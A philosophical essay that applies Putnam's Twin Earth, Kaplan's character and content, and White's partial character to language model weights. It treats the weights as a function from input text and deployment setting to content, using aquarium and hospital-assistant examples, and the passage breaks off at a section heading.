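# Language model weights as a function from prompts and deployment contexts to contents

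## Narrow content, character and the parts of a deployed language model

The *content* of a thought or sentence is what it represents, and it determines the conditions under which the thought or sentence is true. For example, the belief that water is liquid at room temperature represents a substance as having a property, and the belief is true if the substance has that property. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about whether the state of a thinker's brain is enough to fix content or whether the thinker's surroundings and history matter too. On one intermediate view, the brain state fixes a rule that yields a content only when combined with a context.

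Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be treated the same way. Training gives a model a huge set of numbers, its *weights*, which stay the same from one conversation to the next while the text and circumstances change.

### Twin Earth and wide content

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked two assumptions that he found throughout earlier work on meaning. The first was that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word applies to. Putnam restricted "psychological state" to states that do not presuppose the existence of anyone or anything besides the person who has them. He called these states narrow and contrasted them with wide states such as jealousy, which in the ordinary sense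 of the word requires that the rival exist. Together, the two assumptions imply that people in the same narrow state must apply a word to the same things.

Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth. It matches Earth, down to its English speakers, except that its lakes and rivers contain XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet had the chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and interior monologue. Yet Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ. If Oscar had come across a glass of XYZ, he might well have called it water, and he would have been wrong. Speakers use the word for whatever is the same liquid as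 the stuff they and their neighbours have been calling "water", and it may take centuries to find out what makes something the same liquid.

The story has a small flaw, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out. Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars cannot be exact duplicates. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. His word "elm" still applied to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. On a planet where people had switched the two words, an exact duplicate of Putnam would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

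That argument was about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, but Twin Oscar, who has never come across water, does not. Burge also gave a case that depends on how other people use a word rather than on chemistry. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Since arthritis is a disease of the joints, he is mistaken. If he were the same internally but had grown up among people who use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, he would have a different belief, which could be true. Burge thought such cases could be made for almost any sort of word, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes his list, which includes colour adjectives, abstract nouns and action verbs.

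Philosophers call content of this sort *wide* because it depends partly on a system's surroundings or history. *Narrow* content depends entirely on the system's internal properties, so exact duplicates must share it. Many philosophers now hold that most ordinary content is wide, but some, such as Gabriel Segal, disagree. Segal doubts that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in a thigh has the concept of arthritis. On his account, the person has some other concept and attaches it to the wrong word.

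### Why keep narrow content as well

One can accept Putnam's and Burge's cases without giving up narrow content, because a belief could have both wide and narrow content. Several arguments support this view.

One argument is about explaining behaviour. When Oscar and Twin Oscar are thirsty, they both reach for the jug, and it would be odd if the two actions needed different explanations. Yet their beliefs differ in wide content. In 1987 Jerry Fodor argued that the contents which cause behaviour must depend only on what is inside the agent, since a distant lake can affect what Oscar does only by first affecting Oscar. Burge replied that causes can be local even if psychologists classify mental states by their normal surroundings. For example, we distinguish a heart from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. By 1995 Fodor, the argument's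 best-known advocate, had dropped the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

A puzzle of Saul Kripke's seems to meet that reply better, because it concerns reasoning rather than causes. Pierre grows up in France and believes what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He then moves to England, picks up English by ear, and comes to believe what he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. The wide contents of his beliefs contradict each other, but he has made no mistake that thinking harder could reveal. Wide content is therefore unsuited to describing how things look to Pierre. Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need an account of the world according to Pierre, but doubts that it can be narrow, leaving out Pierre's surroundings.

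Narrow content has proved hard to define. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, Stephen White (1982) and Fodor (1987) proposed that it is a function from contexts to wide contents. Oscar and Twin Oscar share this function, which returns beliefs about H2O for Oscar and about XYZ for Twin Oscar. A description such as "the clear liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here" is a more obvious and less abstract candidate, but "liquid", "sky" and "lake" may themselves have wide contents, in which case the description does not belong to the inner state alone.

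Putnam had already noticed a familiar example of this in indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference shifts with the occasion of use. When Putnam and his duplicate each think "I have a headache", each thought is about the man thinking it, though the two men need not differ in how they conceive of themselves. Putnam suggested that "water" also has an indexical component, which nobody had noticed.

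### Kaplan on character and content

The standard theory of indexicals comes from David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977). If two people say "I was insulted yesterday" on different days, they say different things, and one may be right and the other wrong. Kaplan called what is said the content. In another sense, the words mean the same both times, and Kaplan called this shared meaning their *character*. It is the rule, set by the conventions of the language, that determines a content in each context. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer.

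The theory has two steps:

- Character takes a *context of use* and gives a content.
- Content takes a *circumstance of evaluation* and gives, for a whole sentence, a truth value.

A context has an agent (roughly, the speaker), a time, a place and the possible world they belong to. A circumstance is a possible state of the world, actual or imagined, usually paired with a time, in which we evaluate whether what was said is true.

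At noon on 4 May 2026, Amira says "I am in Paris now" in Paris, and Ben says it in Lyon. The sentence has the same character in both cases, a function that takes the agent and time of the context and returns the content that this agent is in Paris at this time.

| | Amira | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Amira, noon on 4 May 2026, Paris, the actual world | Ben, noon on 4 May 2026, Lyon, the actual world |
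| Content | that Amira is in Paris at noon on 4 May 2026 | that Ben is in Paris at noon on 4 May 2026 |
| Truth value as things are | true | false |
| Truth value if they had swapped cities | false | true |

The last two rows keep each content the same and change only the circumstance. Ben's being in Lyon can affect whether the content is true, but it does not affect what he says, because the sentence contains no "here" and its character does not depend on the place of the context.

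Kaplan insisted on separating context from circumstance, and his example "I do not exist" shows why. What he would say with those words is false, but it could have been true, since he might never have been born. If we instead used the rule for "I" to find a speaker in the imagined circumstance, the sentence would be true there only if that speaker did not exist there. That is impossible, so it would follow that Kaplan exists necessarily. The rule for "I" therefore applies only in the context of use, where it picks out a person. We then evaluate what was said about that person in a given circumstance, whether or not anyone there is speaking.

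Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, made the order of the steps explicit by coding a simplified version of Kaplan's logic in a program that checks proofs. In their code, a content is a function from worlds to true or false, and a character is a function from contexts to contents. Their contexts include an agent and a world but leave out time and place, which they didn't need for their purposes.

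Kaplan thought of character as what a competent user of the language knows, and a person can know an expression's character without knowing which content it has given. Someone who wakes on a night train and says "I am in Paris now" understands the sentence but may not know whether it is true. Most words don't behave like "I". In *Demonstratives*, the sentence "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077" has a fixed character, which gives the same content whoever says it and whenever they say it. Extending the treatment to "water" therefore goes beyond Kaplan, and it needs a different kind of context, the one in which the speaker acquired the word. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth, his thoughts would still be about H2O, at least for a while, because that is the liquid around which he acquired the word "water". White's "partial character" adds a step to Kaplan's rule to account for this.

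### How a model processes text

A language model takes text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write a trained model of any kind as a function *f* with parameters θ, applied to an input *x*. In a language model, θ stands for the weights and *x* for the text. Several stages lie between the weights and the text.

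**Tokens.** A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, which are strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes fragments. Byte pair encoding, a common way to build a tokenizer, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The resulting tokenizer might split "highest" into "high" and "est". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). Every token has an identifying number, and the model receives only these numbers, which *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a basic difference from human readers.

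**Embeddings.** The model looks up each token's number in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Training sets the table's entries, which are part of the weights. Synonyms end up with similar embeddings, and *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes embeddings as encoding regularities that hold across contexts and even across languages. The entry for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or savings, so one might take it to be the meaning the word carries into every use. The entries don't encode word order, so in the scheme described in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the model adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position.

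**Attention.** In this step, the surrounding text begins to affect the vector at each word. Three matrices of weights turn the vector at each position into three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "bank", the model compares its query with the key at every position it can draw on, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A large sum means a close match. After some scaling, the softmax function converts the sums into positive shares that add up to one. The model multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results, and adds the total to the vector at "bank". A large share can come from "river" in "the river bank" and from "savings" in "the savings bank".

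*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) explains that most chatbots use models that draw only on earlier text. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" therefore contains no information from the word "river". Only the vectors from "river" onward can combine information from both words.

**Layers.** After attention, another block of weights transforms the vector at each position separately. The model repeats both operations through many layers. The resulting vectors depend on context, so two occurrences of the same word start with the same embedding but end up with different vectors if different text came before them.

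An experiment on emphasis gives some idea of what the later stages add. For *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal vectors, to estimate how strongly speakers stress each word. On the embeddings, which do not depend on context, the probe scored 62.9 per cent, close to the baseline. The context-dependent vectors held information about stress beyond what the word's identity provided.

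**Output.** The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often partly at random, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds, and in each round after the first, the input includes the tokens the model has already generated.

### What stays fixed and what changes

People seldom use a model on its own. A program that van Duijn and colleagues call the *harness* assembles the text, calls the model and handles the answer. The text usually opens with a *system prompt*, written by the company that offers the service, which gives instructions about the assistant's role and manner and perhaps today's date. The user's messages follow. Many products also use *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to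 the text. The model receives all of this as tokens. *Input text* here means everything the model reads in a run, including its own earlier output.

The input text can change how a model handles a word without changing its weights. Suppose a prompt lists six film reviews, with "blue" after each favourable one and "green" after each hostile one, and ends with a seventh review. A capable model will continue with the right colour, even if nothing in its training linked "blue" with praise. This is *in-context learning*, a change in how a model handles a task or a word that comes from the input text alone. In the study of emphasis, the researchers used labelled examples both for ordinary training and in prompts. They fitted the probe to some of the examples, which changed the probe's numbers. They also put examples into prompts, which gave the model more input but left its weights unchanged.

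| Part | From one conversation to the next |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer and vocabulary | same |
| Weights, including the embedding table and the attention matrices | same |
| Attention shares and context-dependent vectors | computed afresh from the input text |
| System prompt | often the same within one product; the company can rewrite it at any time |
| Messages, retrieved documents, the model's earlier output | different |

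Attention depends on both the weights and the text. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are weights, but the shares of attention computed with them vary with the text. A model's name doesn't guarantee the same weights over time, since a company can train the model further or put a new one behind the same name. Until then the weights are static in use, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* puts it, and the model does not keep learning from its conversations.

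The table leaves out the *setting* of a run, which also changes. Every run has a setting, which consists of when and where the run happens, at whose request and for whose benefit, whether or not the input text mentions any of this. Engineers use the word "context" for the input text, and they call the amount of it a model can take in the "context window", which by 2025 had grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as a million. Kaplan's contexts consist of an agent, a time, a place and a world, so they look more like the setting than the input text.

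The proposal treats a model's trained weights as a rule of the same general kind as Kaplan's character, which stays the same across uses and gives a content only in a context. Here the context is the input text and the setting, and the rule determines from it what a word or an internal state of the model represents on a given occasion. If the proposal is right, how much of the meaning comes from the weights, and how much from the prompt?

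## Trained weights as a function from contexts to contents

To compare what the weights and the prompt contribute, we need to specify the rule's inputs and outputs exactly. Kaplan's rule for "I" takes one context, the occasion of speech, but a rule that also covers "water" has to take two contexts.

### White's two contexts

Suppose Oscar stands in Bristol and thinks "There is water here". His thought is true if there is H2O in Bristol. A spaceship then drops him in the matching town on Twin Earth, where he looks at the harbour and thinks the same words. "Here" refers to the new town as soon as he lands. But "water" still refers to H2O, the liquid he was around when he learned the word, so his thought is false.

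Neither town's surroundings can explain what both words refer to. If we went only by where Oscar is now, he would have the true thought that there is XYZ in Twin Bristol. He would still be thinking about Bristol if we went only by where he learned the words.

Stephen White's "Partial Character and the Language of Thought" (1982), later the first chapter of his book *The unity of the self* (1991), distinguishes the context in which a thinker acquired a mental state (the *context of acquisition*) from the context in which the state occurs (the *context of occurrence*). White's *partial character* is a function that takes a context of acquisition and returns another function, which takes a context of occurrence and returns a wide content. The partial character of Oscar's thought takes Earth and returns a rule about H2O. That rule maps Bristol to the content that there is H2O in Bristol, and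 Twin Bristol to the content that there is H2O in Twin Bristol. Twin Oscar's thought has the same partial character, but he acquired the thought on Twin Earth, so the function returns the parallel rule about XYZ.

Fodor's version has one step. It puts a thinker's history and present surroundings into a single larger context, and it yields the same contents.

White's version suits a language model better than a person, because a model's training is over before its first conversation begins and either context can change without the other. If Oscar settled on Twin Earth, his thoughts would seem to shift gradually from being about H2O to being about XYZ without his noticing, which philosophers call slow switching. A model's acquisition context changes only if someone trains it further, for instance on Twin Earth's books, and its weights would then probably change too.

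### The definition

Let w be a model's weights. They fix a function F_w, which works in two steps:

F_w(a)(p, d) = c

Here a is the acquisition context, p is the input text, d is the setting, and c is a content. Because a is fixed for any existing model, F_w(a) is the part that resembles Kaplan's character, with p and d as its context.

**Weights (w).** Weights do nothing without a program that specifies how to use them, so the definition takes the program and the tokenizer as given. With those held constant, exact copies of a model share F_w, as they must if F_w is to count as narrow. *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* (2004), a set of lecture notes, raises the question of whether a function of this kind lets the rest of a person's mind vary when we imagine one of their beliefs in a different context. F_w does not allow this, because it holds all the weights fixed, and even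 one more round of training gives a different function. F_w is therefore defined only for acquisition contexts in which training could have produced exactly those weights.

The **acquisition context (a)** is the world in which people wrote the training text, including the things they were writing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that this world can make a difference even though a model receives only the text. They imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when he reads that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, despite having no other information about him. He can refer to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to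 Peano. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the pattern would not be about anyone.

A model trained on that sentence receives a string with the same history. Whether the model is like Luke depends on whether it belongs to the community of people who use the name. Mandelkern and Linzen find nothing decisive either way, though chatbots look to them much closer to Luke than to the ants. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite reference. For example, British and American writers use "football" for different games, and if nothing in the prompt or setting favours either one, F_w may have no single content to return.

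The physicist Joo Yull Rhee writes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) that events shape what people do, which shapes their language, which supplies the training data, which shapes the weights. Rhee also reports a stricter view held by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who require that a model's internal states carry information about things in the world and have a history of selection that gives them the function of carrying it. On their view, an account of the weights' contents would have to include how training selected the weights as well as who wrote the text.

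*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the comparison with Luke. Kripke held that to borrow a name from other people, one must intend to use it for whatever they use it for. Luke meets this requirement without knowing anything about Peano. If a model can't have this intention, it hasn't borrowed the name, and F_w returns no content for the name in any context. Luke's case refutes only the stronger requirement that speakers refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because the person who fits his belief is Gödel. The definition of F_w therefore assumes that models either can have the intention Kripke requires or don't need it.

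The input text p is only a sequence of tokens. If software retrieves a report about a tank, the report's words are part of p. The setting d includes who wrote the report, which tank the writer meant, the time and place of the run, and the people it serves.

**Content (c).** This is a content in Kaplan's sense. We can treat the content of a whole sentence as the set of possible states of the world in which the sentence is true. Such sets are coarse, since "Seven is a prime number" and "Two plus two is four" are true in every possible state of the world and so get the same content. But they are good enough for sentences about what is in a tank.

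A run produces many sentences and far more vectors, so we have to specify which of them has content c. We take c to be the content of the last sentence in p. Since p includes everything the model has generated so far, a sentence the model has just finished is the last one in p. We could also define the function for an internal vector by specifying its layer and position.

### Two networks and a tank

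In a thought experiment, people can travel between two planets. The liquid people call "water" is H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other. By an unlikely coincidence, writers on both planets have produced the same texts, character for character. Engineers on each planet train a network on these texts, using the same program, the same random starting numbers and the same order of examples, so the two networks have identical weights.

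Suppose an aquarium runs one of the networks and asks it what is in a certain tank. The software always picks the most probable token, so both networks would give the same answer, "The tank contains water." The prompt is the same each time, and the setting determines which tank the answer is about. We can vary the planet the training text comes from and the liquid in the tank.

| Situation | "Water" in the training text names | Liquid in the tank | Content of the output | Truth value |
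|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2O | H2O | that the tank contains H2O | true |
| 2 | H2O | XYZ | that the tank contains H2O | false |
| 3 | XYZ | H2O | that the tank contains XYZ | false |
| 4 | XYZ | XYZ | that the tank contains XYZ | true |

Situations 1 and 3 have the same weights, prompt, answer and liquid in the tank, but the answer is true in one and false in the other because the acquisition context differs. The content is the same in situations 1 and 2, and the liquid determines whether it is true. Situation 2 is like Oscar's trip, with a network from the H2O planet describing a tank of XYZ. If the tank held sulphuric acid, the answer would be false whichever network gave it.

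The content column relies on Putnam's view of "water" and on the comparison with Luke. Someone who agrees with Segal that ordinary content is already narrow would put the same content in all four rows.

The example works only if the texts do not reveal the hidden difference, even indirectly. If the chemists on one planet had published the formula H2O and those on the other had published XYZ, the texts would differ, and almost certainly the weights would too, so the networks would no longer be duplicates. XYZ may freeze at a different temperature from H2O, but only if this has had no effect on what anyone wrote. Similarly, the liquids in Putnam's story can behave differently as long as neither Oscar has observed a difference.

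Adding the same chemistry to both sets of texts could remove the difference in content between the two networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Oscar with an expert chemist who thinks of water explicitly as H2O. The chemist's duplicate on Twin Earth also has beliefs about H2O, and wrongly thinks that it fills the lakes there. Similarly, if both planets' books described H2O in full and called it "water", the word might be about H2O for both networks.

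The water example is artificial because the training text of real models contains a lot of chemistry. Examples with names are less artificial. Someone could have written the same few sentences about a different man called Peano, and a network trained on them would have had the same weights.

### The diagonal proposition

A visitor who reads "The tank contains water." on the aquarium's screen without knowing which planet the network came from doesn't know whether the sentence is about H2O or XYZ. The sentence is still informative, and Robert Stalnaker's *diagonal proposition* describes the information it conveys.

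Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* starts from the point that the facts affect a sentence's truth in two ways. They determine the sentence's content and whether that content is true. The grid below shows both. Each row takes the content the answer has in one of the four situations, and the columns give that content's truth value in each situation.

| Content as fixed in | True in situation 1? | True in situation 2? | True in situation 3? | True in situation 4? |
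|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 (H2O) | **true** | false | true | false |
| Situation 2 (H2O) | true | **false** | true | false |
| Situation 3 (XYZ) | false | true | **false** | true |
| Situation 4 (XYZ) | false | true | false | **true** |

The bold cells run from the top left to the bottom right. In each, the same situation determines both the content and its truth value, so these cells match the truth values in the earlier table. The diagonal proposition is true in situations 1 and 4 and false in 2 and 3. Roughly, it is the proposition that the tank contains whatever the writers of the training text called "water". No row has this pattern, so the diagonal proposition differs from both contents the sentence can have.

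Visitors who trust the network can therefore rule out situations 2 and 3, even if they know nothing about its origin. If they know that it came from the H2O planet, only situations 1 and 2 remain, and in both the diagonal matches the ordinary content. The diagonal is useful when the acquisition context is in doubt. It also gives the two networks a shared truth condition, which F_w does not provide until we supply an acquisition context.

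Stalnaker devised the diagonal for sentences such as "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Both names refer to Venus, so on Kripke's account of names the sentence could not have been false. Yet it can be news to someone who thinks the bright object in the evening sky is different from the one in the morning sky. That person learns the diagonal proposition, which is false in situations where people gave the names to two different objects.

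Stalnaker also explains how his grids differ from Kaplan's characters, which they resemble. The character of "I" helps to explain why a sentence has the content it has. A Stalnaker grid doesn't explain the sentence's content, because we have to work out that content in each situation before we can fill in the cells. Someone who knew what the writers on each planet were talking about could fill in the tank grid without examining the weights. The grid therefore doesn't show that the weights contain a rule about water in the way that an English speaker knows a rule about "I".

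The diagonal covers only situations in which the network exists and produces the sentence. Suppose a network outputs "Nobody has ever built a language model." The content of this sentence was true in 1900, but the diagonal is false in every situation it covers.

The philosopher David Chalmers defines a similar function that avoids this limit. In *The Components of Content* (1995), a concept's *primary intension* gives what the concept would refer to if a given situation turned out to be the actual one. The situation need not contain the concept. For example, Chalmers can apply his present concept "I" to a situation in which he is in a coma, and it picks out the man in the coma. To find the primary intension of "water", he asks what water would turn out to be if the lakes turned out to contain XYZ. One could ask a language model the same question. The two aquarium networks would give identical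 answers, so the test might pick out something they share, but it would be hard to tell whether it measured what their word means or what they had read about Twin Earth.

### What the network computes

*LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) describes the function that a computer calculates when it runs a network. This function maps a sequence of tokens to a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so it is not F_w. After "The tank contains", a network might give "water" a probability of 0.9. That is the probability that "water" comes next in the text, not the probability that there is water in the tank. It would be 0.9 in all four situations, because neither the acquisition context nor the setting is an input to the calculation. They can affect the result only through the text and the weights.

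If we add a way of choosing tokens and a rule for when to stop, we get a function from texts to texts. Schlangen also defines a *prompt-induced function*, in which the prompt's instructions and examples stay fixed and only the item to work on changes. For example, a prompt might contain the instruction "translate English to French" and the pair "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", followed by a new English phrase. The resulting function takes English phrases and returns French ones, if the model translates correctly. Its inputs and outputs are still strings of characters, and something has to connect those strings with otters for them to be about otters.

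To get from the computed function to F_w, we have to add several things:

- A way of choosing tokens, so that there is a definite sentence instead of a list of probabilities.
- The language of the sentence and its grammar, since the same string can be a sentence in more than one language.
- The acquisition context and the setting.
- A theory of what gives words and internal states their content.

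Different theories of content assign different contents to the same outputs, so the choice of theory largely determines the function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) follows Kripke and holds that a symbol's role in a neural network's calculations does not determine what the symbol refers to. The tank example illustrates this view, since the two networks perform the same calculations but their answers have different contents. The example can't prove the view, because filling in the content column already requires assuming something like it.

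Even a complete F_w would not determine whether the network has asserted anything. The sentence "The tank contains water" has a content in both a short story and an inspection report, but only the writer of the report asserts it. Schlangen treats it as an open question when, if ever, a generated answer counts as an assertion.

The choice of theory also affects how much the weights matter. Luke could refer to Peano after reading only one sentence. If the same is true of networks, a badly trained network that had processed that sentence could refer to Peano too. For English sentences, F_w might then return much the same contents whatever the weights were, and the weights would mainly affect which sentences the network was likely to produce. Rhee accepts that words can inherit their reference through a chain of use, but objects that the chain does not explain how a model selects and combines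 what it has absorbed about a thing in a particular context. Rhee looks for that explanation in the weights and vectors. Unlike English words, the vectors have no public meaning, and the same list of numbers could play a completely different role in a network with other weights.

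## Text the model reads and facts about where it runs

The function F_w takes a pair (p, d), where p is the input text and d is the setting. The input text affects a run only because the model reads it, whereas the setting can affect what an answer is about even if no trace of it reaches the model. In this respect the setting is more like Kaplan's context.

### Facts that nobody has to know

In Kaplan's theory, the context fixes what a word refers to whether or not the speaker knows the facts. John Perry (1997), in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, illustrates this with Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes thinking that one night has passed. When he says "I fell asleep yesterday," he has in mind a day in July 1766, but "yesterday" refers to the day before he speaks, which is in July 1786. His beliefs about the date make no difference as long as he is using the word with its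 ordinary meaning.

A prompt affects the model's computation only through the text that reaches the model. Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "The user works on Ward 7". If a software fault cuts the sentence off before it reaches the model, it has no effect on the computation. If it does get through, it has the same effect whether it is true or false. The ward where the user works stays the same even if the prompt leaves it out or names the wrong one.

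Prompts can also describe situations that could not be contexts in Kaplan's sense. He suggests in *Demonstratives* that the agent of a context has to be at its place at its time, but a prompt can put the assistant in Paris in 1790 and ask it to search the web.

In *How to do things with recorded words*, Bianchi (2013) asks which context determines whether a written or recorded sentence counts as, say, a warning or a promise. She separates this *constitutive* role of context from its *evidential* role, which is to give readers information for working out which context is relevant. The sentence about Ward 7 is evidence about where the user works, but the user's actual workplace helps determine what "this ward" refers to when the user types it.

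Some philosophers use "context" differently from Kaplan. Mazzarella, Negro and Penco (2022), in *Contexts*, treat the context of utterance and the cognitive context as different aspects of context. Stalnaker represents a context as the set of possibilities compatible with what the people in a conversation take for granted. As Ciecierski and Grabarczyk (2020) explain in *The Architecture of Context and Context-Sensitivity*, he argues that speakers have to presuppose that their listeners have the facts needed to interpret them, so those facts will be among the things taken for granted. A system prompt looks much more like a context in this sense, although users often can't see it and so may not share its assumptions. Shared assumptions can also be wrong. If Rip's whole village had slept for twenty years and made the same mistake about the date, "yesterday" would still have referred to a day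 in 1786.

A prompt is evidence, but it is also something a person wrote at a certain time for a certain purpose, and these facts belong to the setting. If a nurse types "By 'the ward' I mean Ward 7", she settles what she means by the phrase in her later messages, even if the software loses that message. Her words are part of p, and the fact that she typed them is part of d.

d has to include whatever facts turn out to affect how the words are interpreted, so we can't replace it with a short list such as speaker, time and place. That list is enough for "I", but Perry points out that "It is yea big" depends on the distance between the speaker's hands. Ciecierski and Grabarczyk trace the general problem to Max Cresswell, who noticed that almost any property of an utterance might matter to its interpretation.

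### Perry's uses of context

Sometimes we use context to work out which word someone is using, in which sense, or even in which language. Perry calls this a *presemantic* use. If teenagers at a camp answer an offer of sauerkraut with "Ich!", it helps to know whether the camp is in Frankfurt or San Francisco. In "I saw her duck under the table", "duck" could be a noun or a verb, and knowing that the woman had lost her pet would help us decide. We need context here only because different words happen to look or sound the same.

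We still need context after identifying the words "I" and "yesterday" and their meanings, because the meanings specify which further facts determine what the words refer to. Perry calls this a *semantic* use of context. It includes anaphora, in which a word takes its reference from another word nearby. In "The pharmacist has gone out. She will be back at two", the word "she" refers to whoever "the pharmacist" refers to. The fact we need can therefore be about who is speaking, as with "I", or about the text, as with this "she".

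Perry later added a *content-supplemental* use, in which context completes what someone says although no word calls for it. Ciecierski and Grabarczyk, who describe his longer list, give the example "It is snowing". Someone who says this usually means it is snowing in a particular place, but the sentence contains no word for the place. Some philosophers think the sentence's grammar includes a hidden element that stands for the place, in which case this would be another semantic use. Perry's list ends with a *pragmatic* use, which concerns what a speaker intends, as when we interpret a hint or a slip of the tongue.

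The parts of a prompt can serve the first three of these purposes. The examples in the table come from an imaginary hospital assistant, except for the film reviews. Engineers call worked examples in a prompt *few-shot examples*. A *tool* is a program the model can call, such as a search of patient records. The harness adds its result to the input text.

| Part of the input text | Identifying a word or its meaning | Fixing reference | Completing what was said |
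|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You assist hospital pharmacists" suggests that a "script" is a prescription | "This service covers Ward 7" gives "the ward" something to refer back to | "All doses are for adults" completes "The limit is 4 mg" |
| Few-shot examples | Film reviews labelled "blue" or "green" show how to use the labels | Seldom, since each example usually has its own people and things | Examples with limits per dose suggest that a bare "4 mg" is per dose too |
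| Retrieved document | A page on kidney disease suggests that "output" means urine | A page that introduces a Dr Shah gives "she" something to refer back to | The heading "Single doses" completes the lines below it |
| Tool result | A list of diagnoses suggests whether "MS" is multiple sclerosis or morphine sulphate | A search that returns one record gives "the patient" something to refer back to | A reading labelled "Ward 7" completes "It is 24 degrees" |

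The labels "blue" and "green" don't quite fit Perry's category of presemantic uses of context. In those uses, a reader relies on context to tell which of a word's existing meanings is intended, but "blue" didn't mean praise until someone wrote the prompt.

A single item often serves two functions, and nothing in the text marks which one it is serving. For example, "You assist staff on Ward 7, the stroke ward" makes medical senses of ambiguous words more likely and also gives "the ward" something to refer back to.

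The same sentence can determine what a phrase refers to or only provide evidence about it. Suppose the system prompt lists the user's workplace as Ward 7, but a nurse from Ward 9 has borrowed the computer. She asks for "this ward's limit", which refers to Ward 9, and the model may well give her the limit for Ward 7, because the system prompt was incorrect evidence about the setting. If she had typed "Ward 7 is full. What is the ward's limit?", "the ward" would have referred to Ward 7 wherever she was.

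What a retrieved document refers to also depends on who wrote it and why, and these facts can change when someone reuses it. Perry's wife used to leave out a blackboard with the message "I have gone to the cafeteria" when she went to dinner before he got home. She could put out the same chalk marks on another evening to make a new statement. Similarly, if a hospital adopts another hospital's page about "the ward" as its own policy, the page becomes a statement about a different ward. It is harder to say which ward the page is about if software copied it and nobody at the adopting hospital has read it.

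### Co-text and context

Linguists call the text around a word its *co-text*. Christoph Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, argues that co-text is part of context but differs in kind from the rest of it. The rest includes the situation people share, what they are doing, and why someone wrote a text. Durt holds that language models have access only to co-text. Co-text covers both the training text and the prompt, so the rest of context includes both the world the training text came from and the setting in which the model runs.

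Durt argues mainly against the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who thinks language models learn some meaning. Manning gives the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one can still learn something about the word from being told that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that knowing how words are connected means knowing some of their meaning, for models as well as people. Durt replies that the oboe explanation helps people only because they already understand some of the words in it, having learned their first words by taking part in activities that already made sense to them. Durt compares someone who knew only how unfamiliar symbols relate to one another to a person who has memorised the patterns in a Chinese book but can't read it.

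Durt adds that sensors and motors would not help, because the model would receive their signals as more data related to other data. As it stands, this argument would apply to people too. Signals from the eye also reach the brain as patterns of activity related to other patterns, so the form in which information arrives can't be what separates people from models. Durt can appeal instead to the shared life that people have before they learn to speak, but that is a difference in history. Sensors also matter to reference, whether or not they give a model understanding. A thermometer on a ward updates part of the input text when the ward warms up, whereas a sentence about the ward in a system prompt stays the same until someone edits it.

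Someone who thinks models understand a great deal can still accept the distinction and agree that a fact about a ward and a sentence about that fact do different things. Durt also thinks that co-text can make up for a lot of missing context, because the patterns in people's writing reflect the situations in which they use language. For example, the wording of a question often shows that the person asking is a nurse at work. But co-text can't make up for a missing fact if nothing in the text indicates it.

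### Two hospitals

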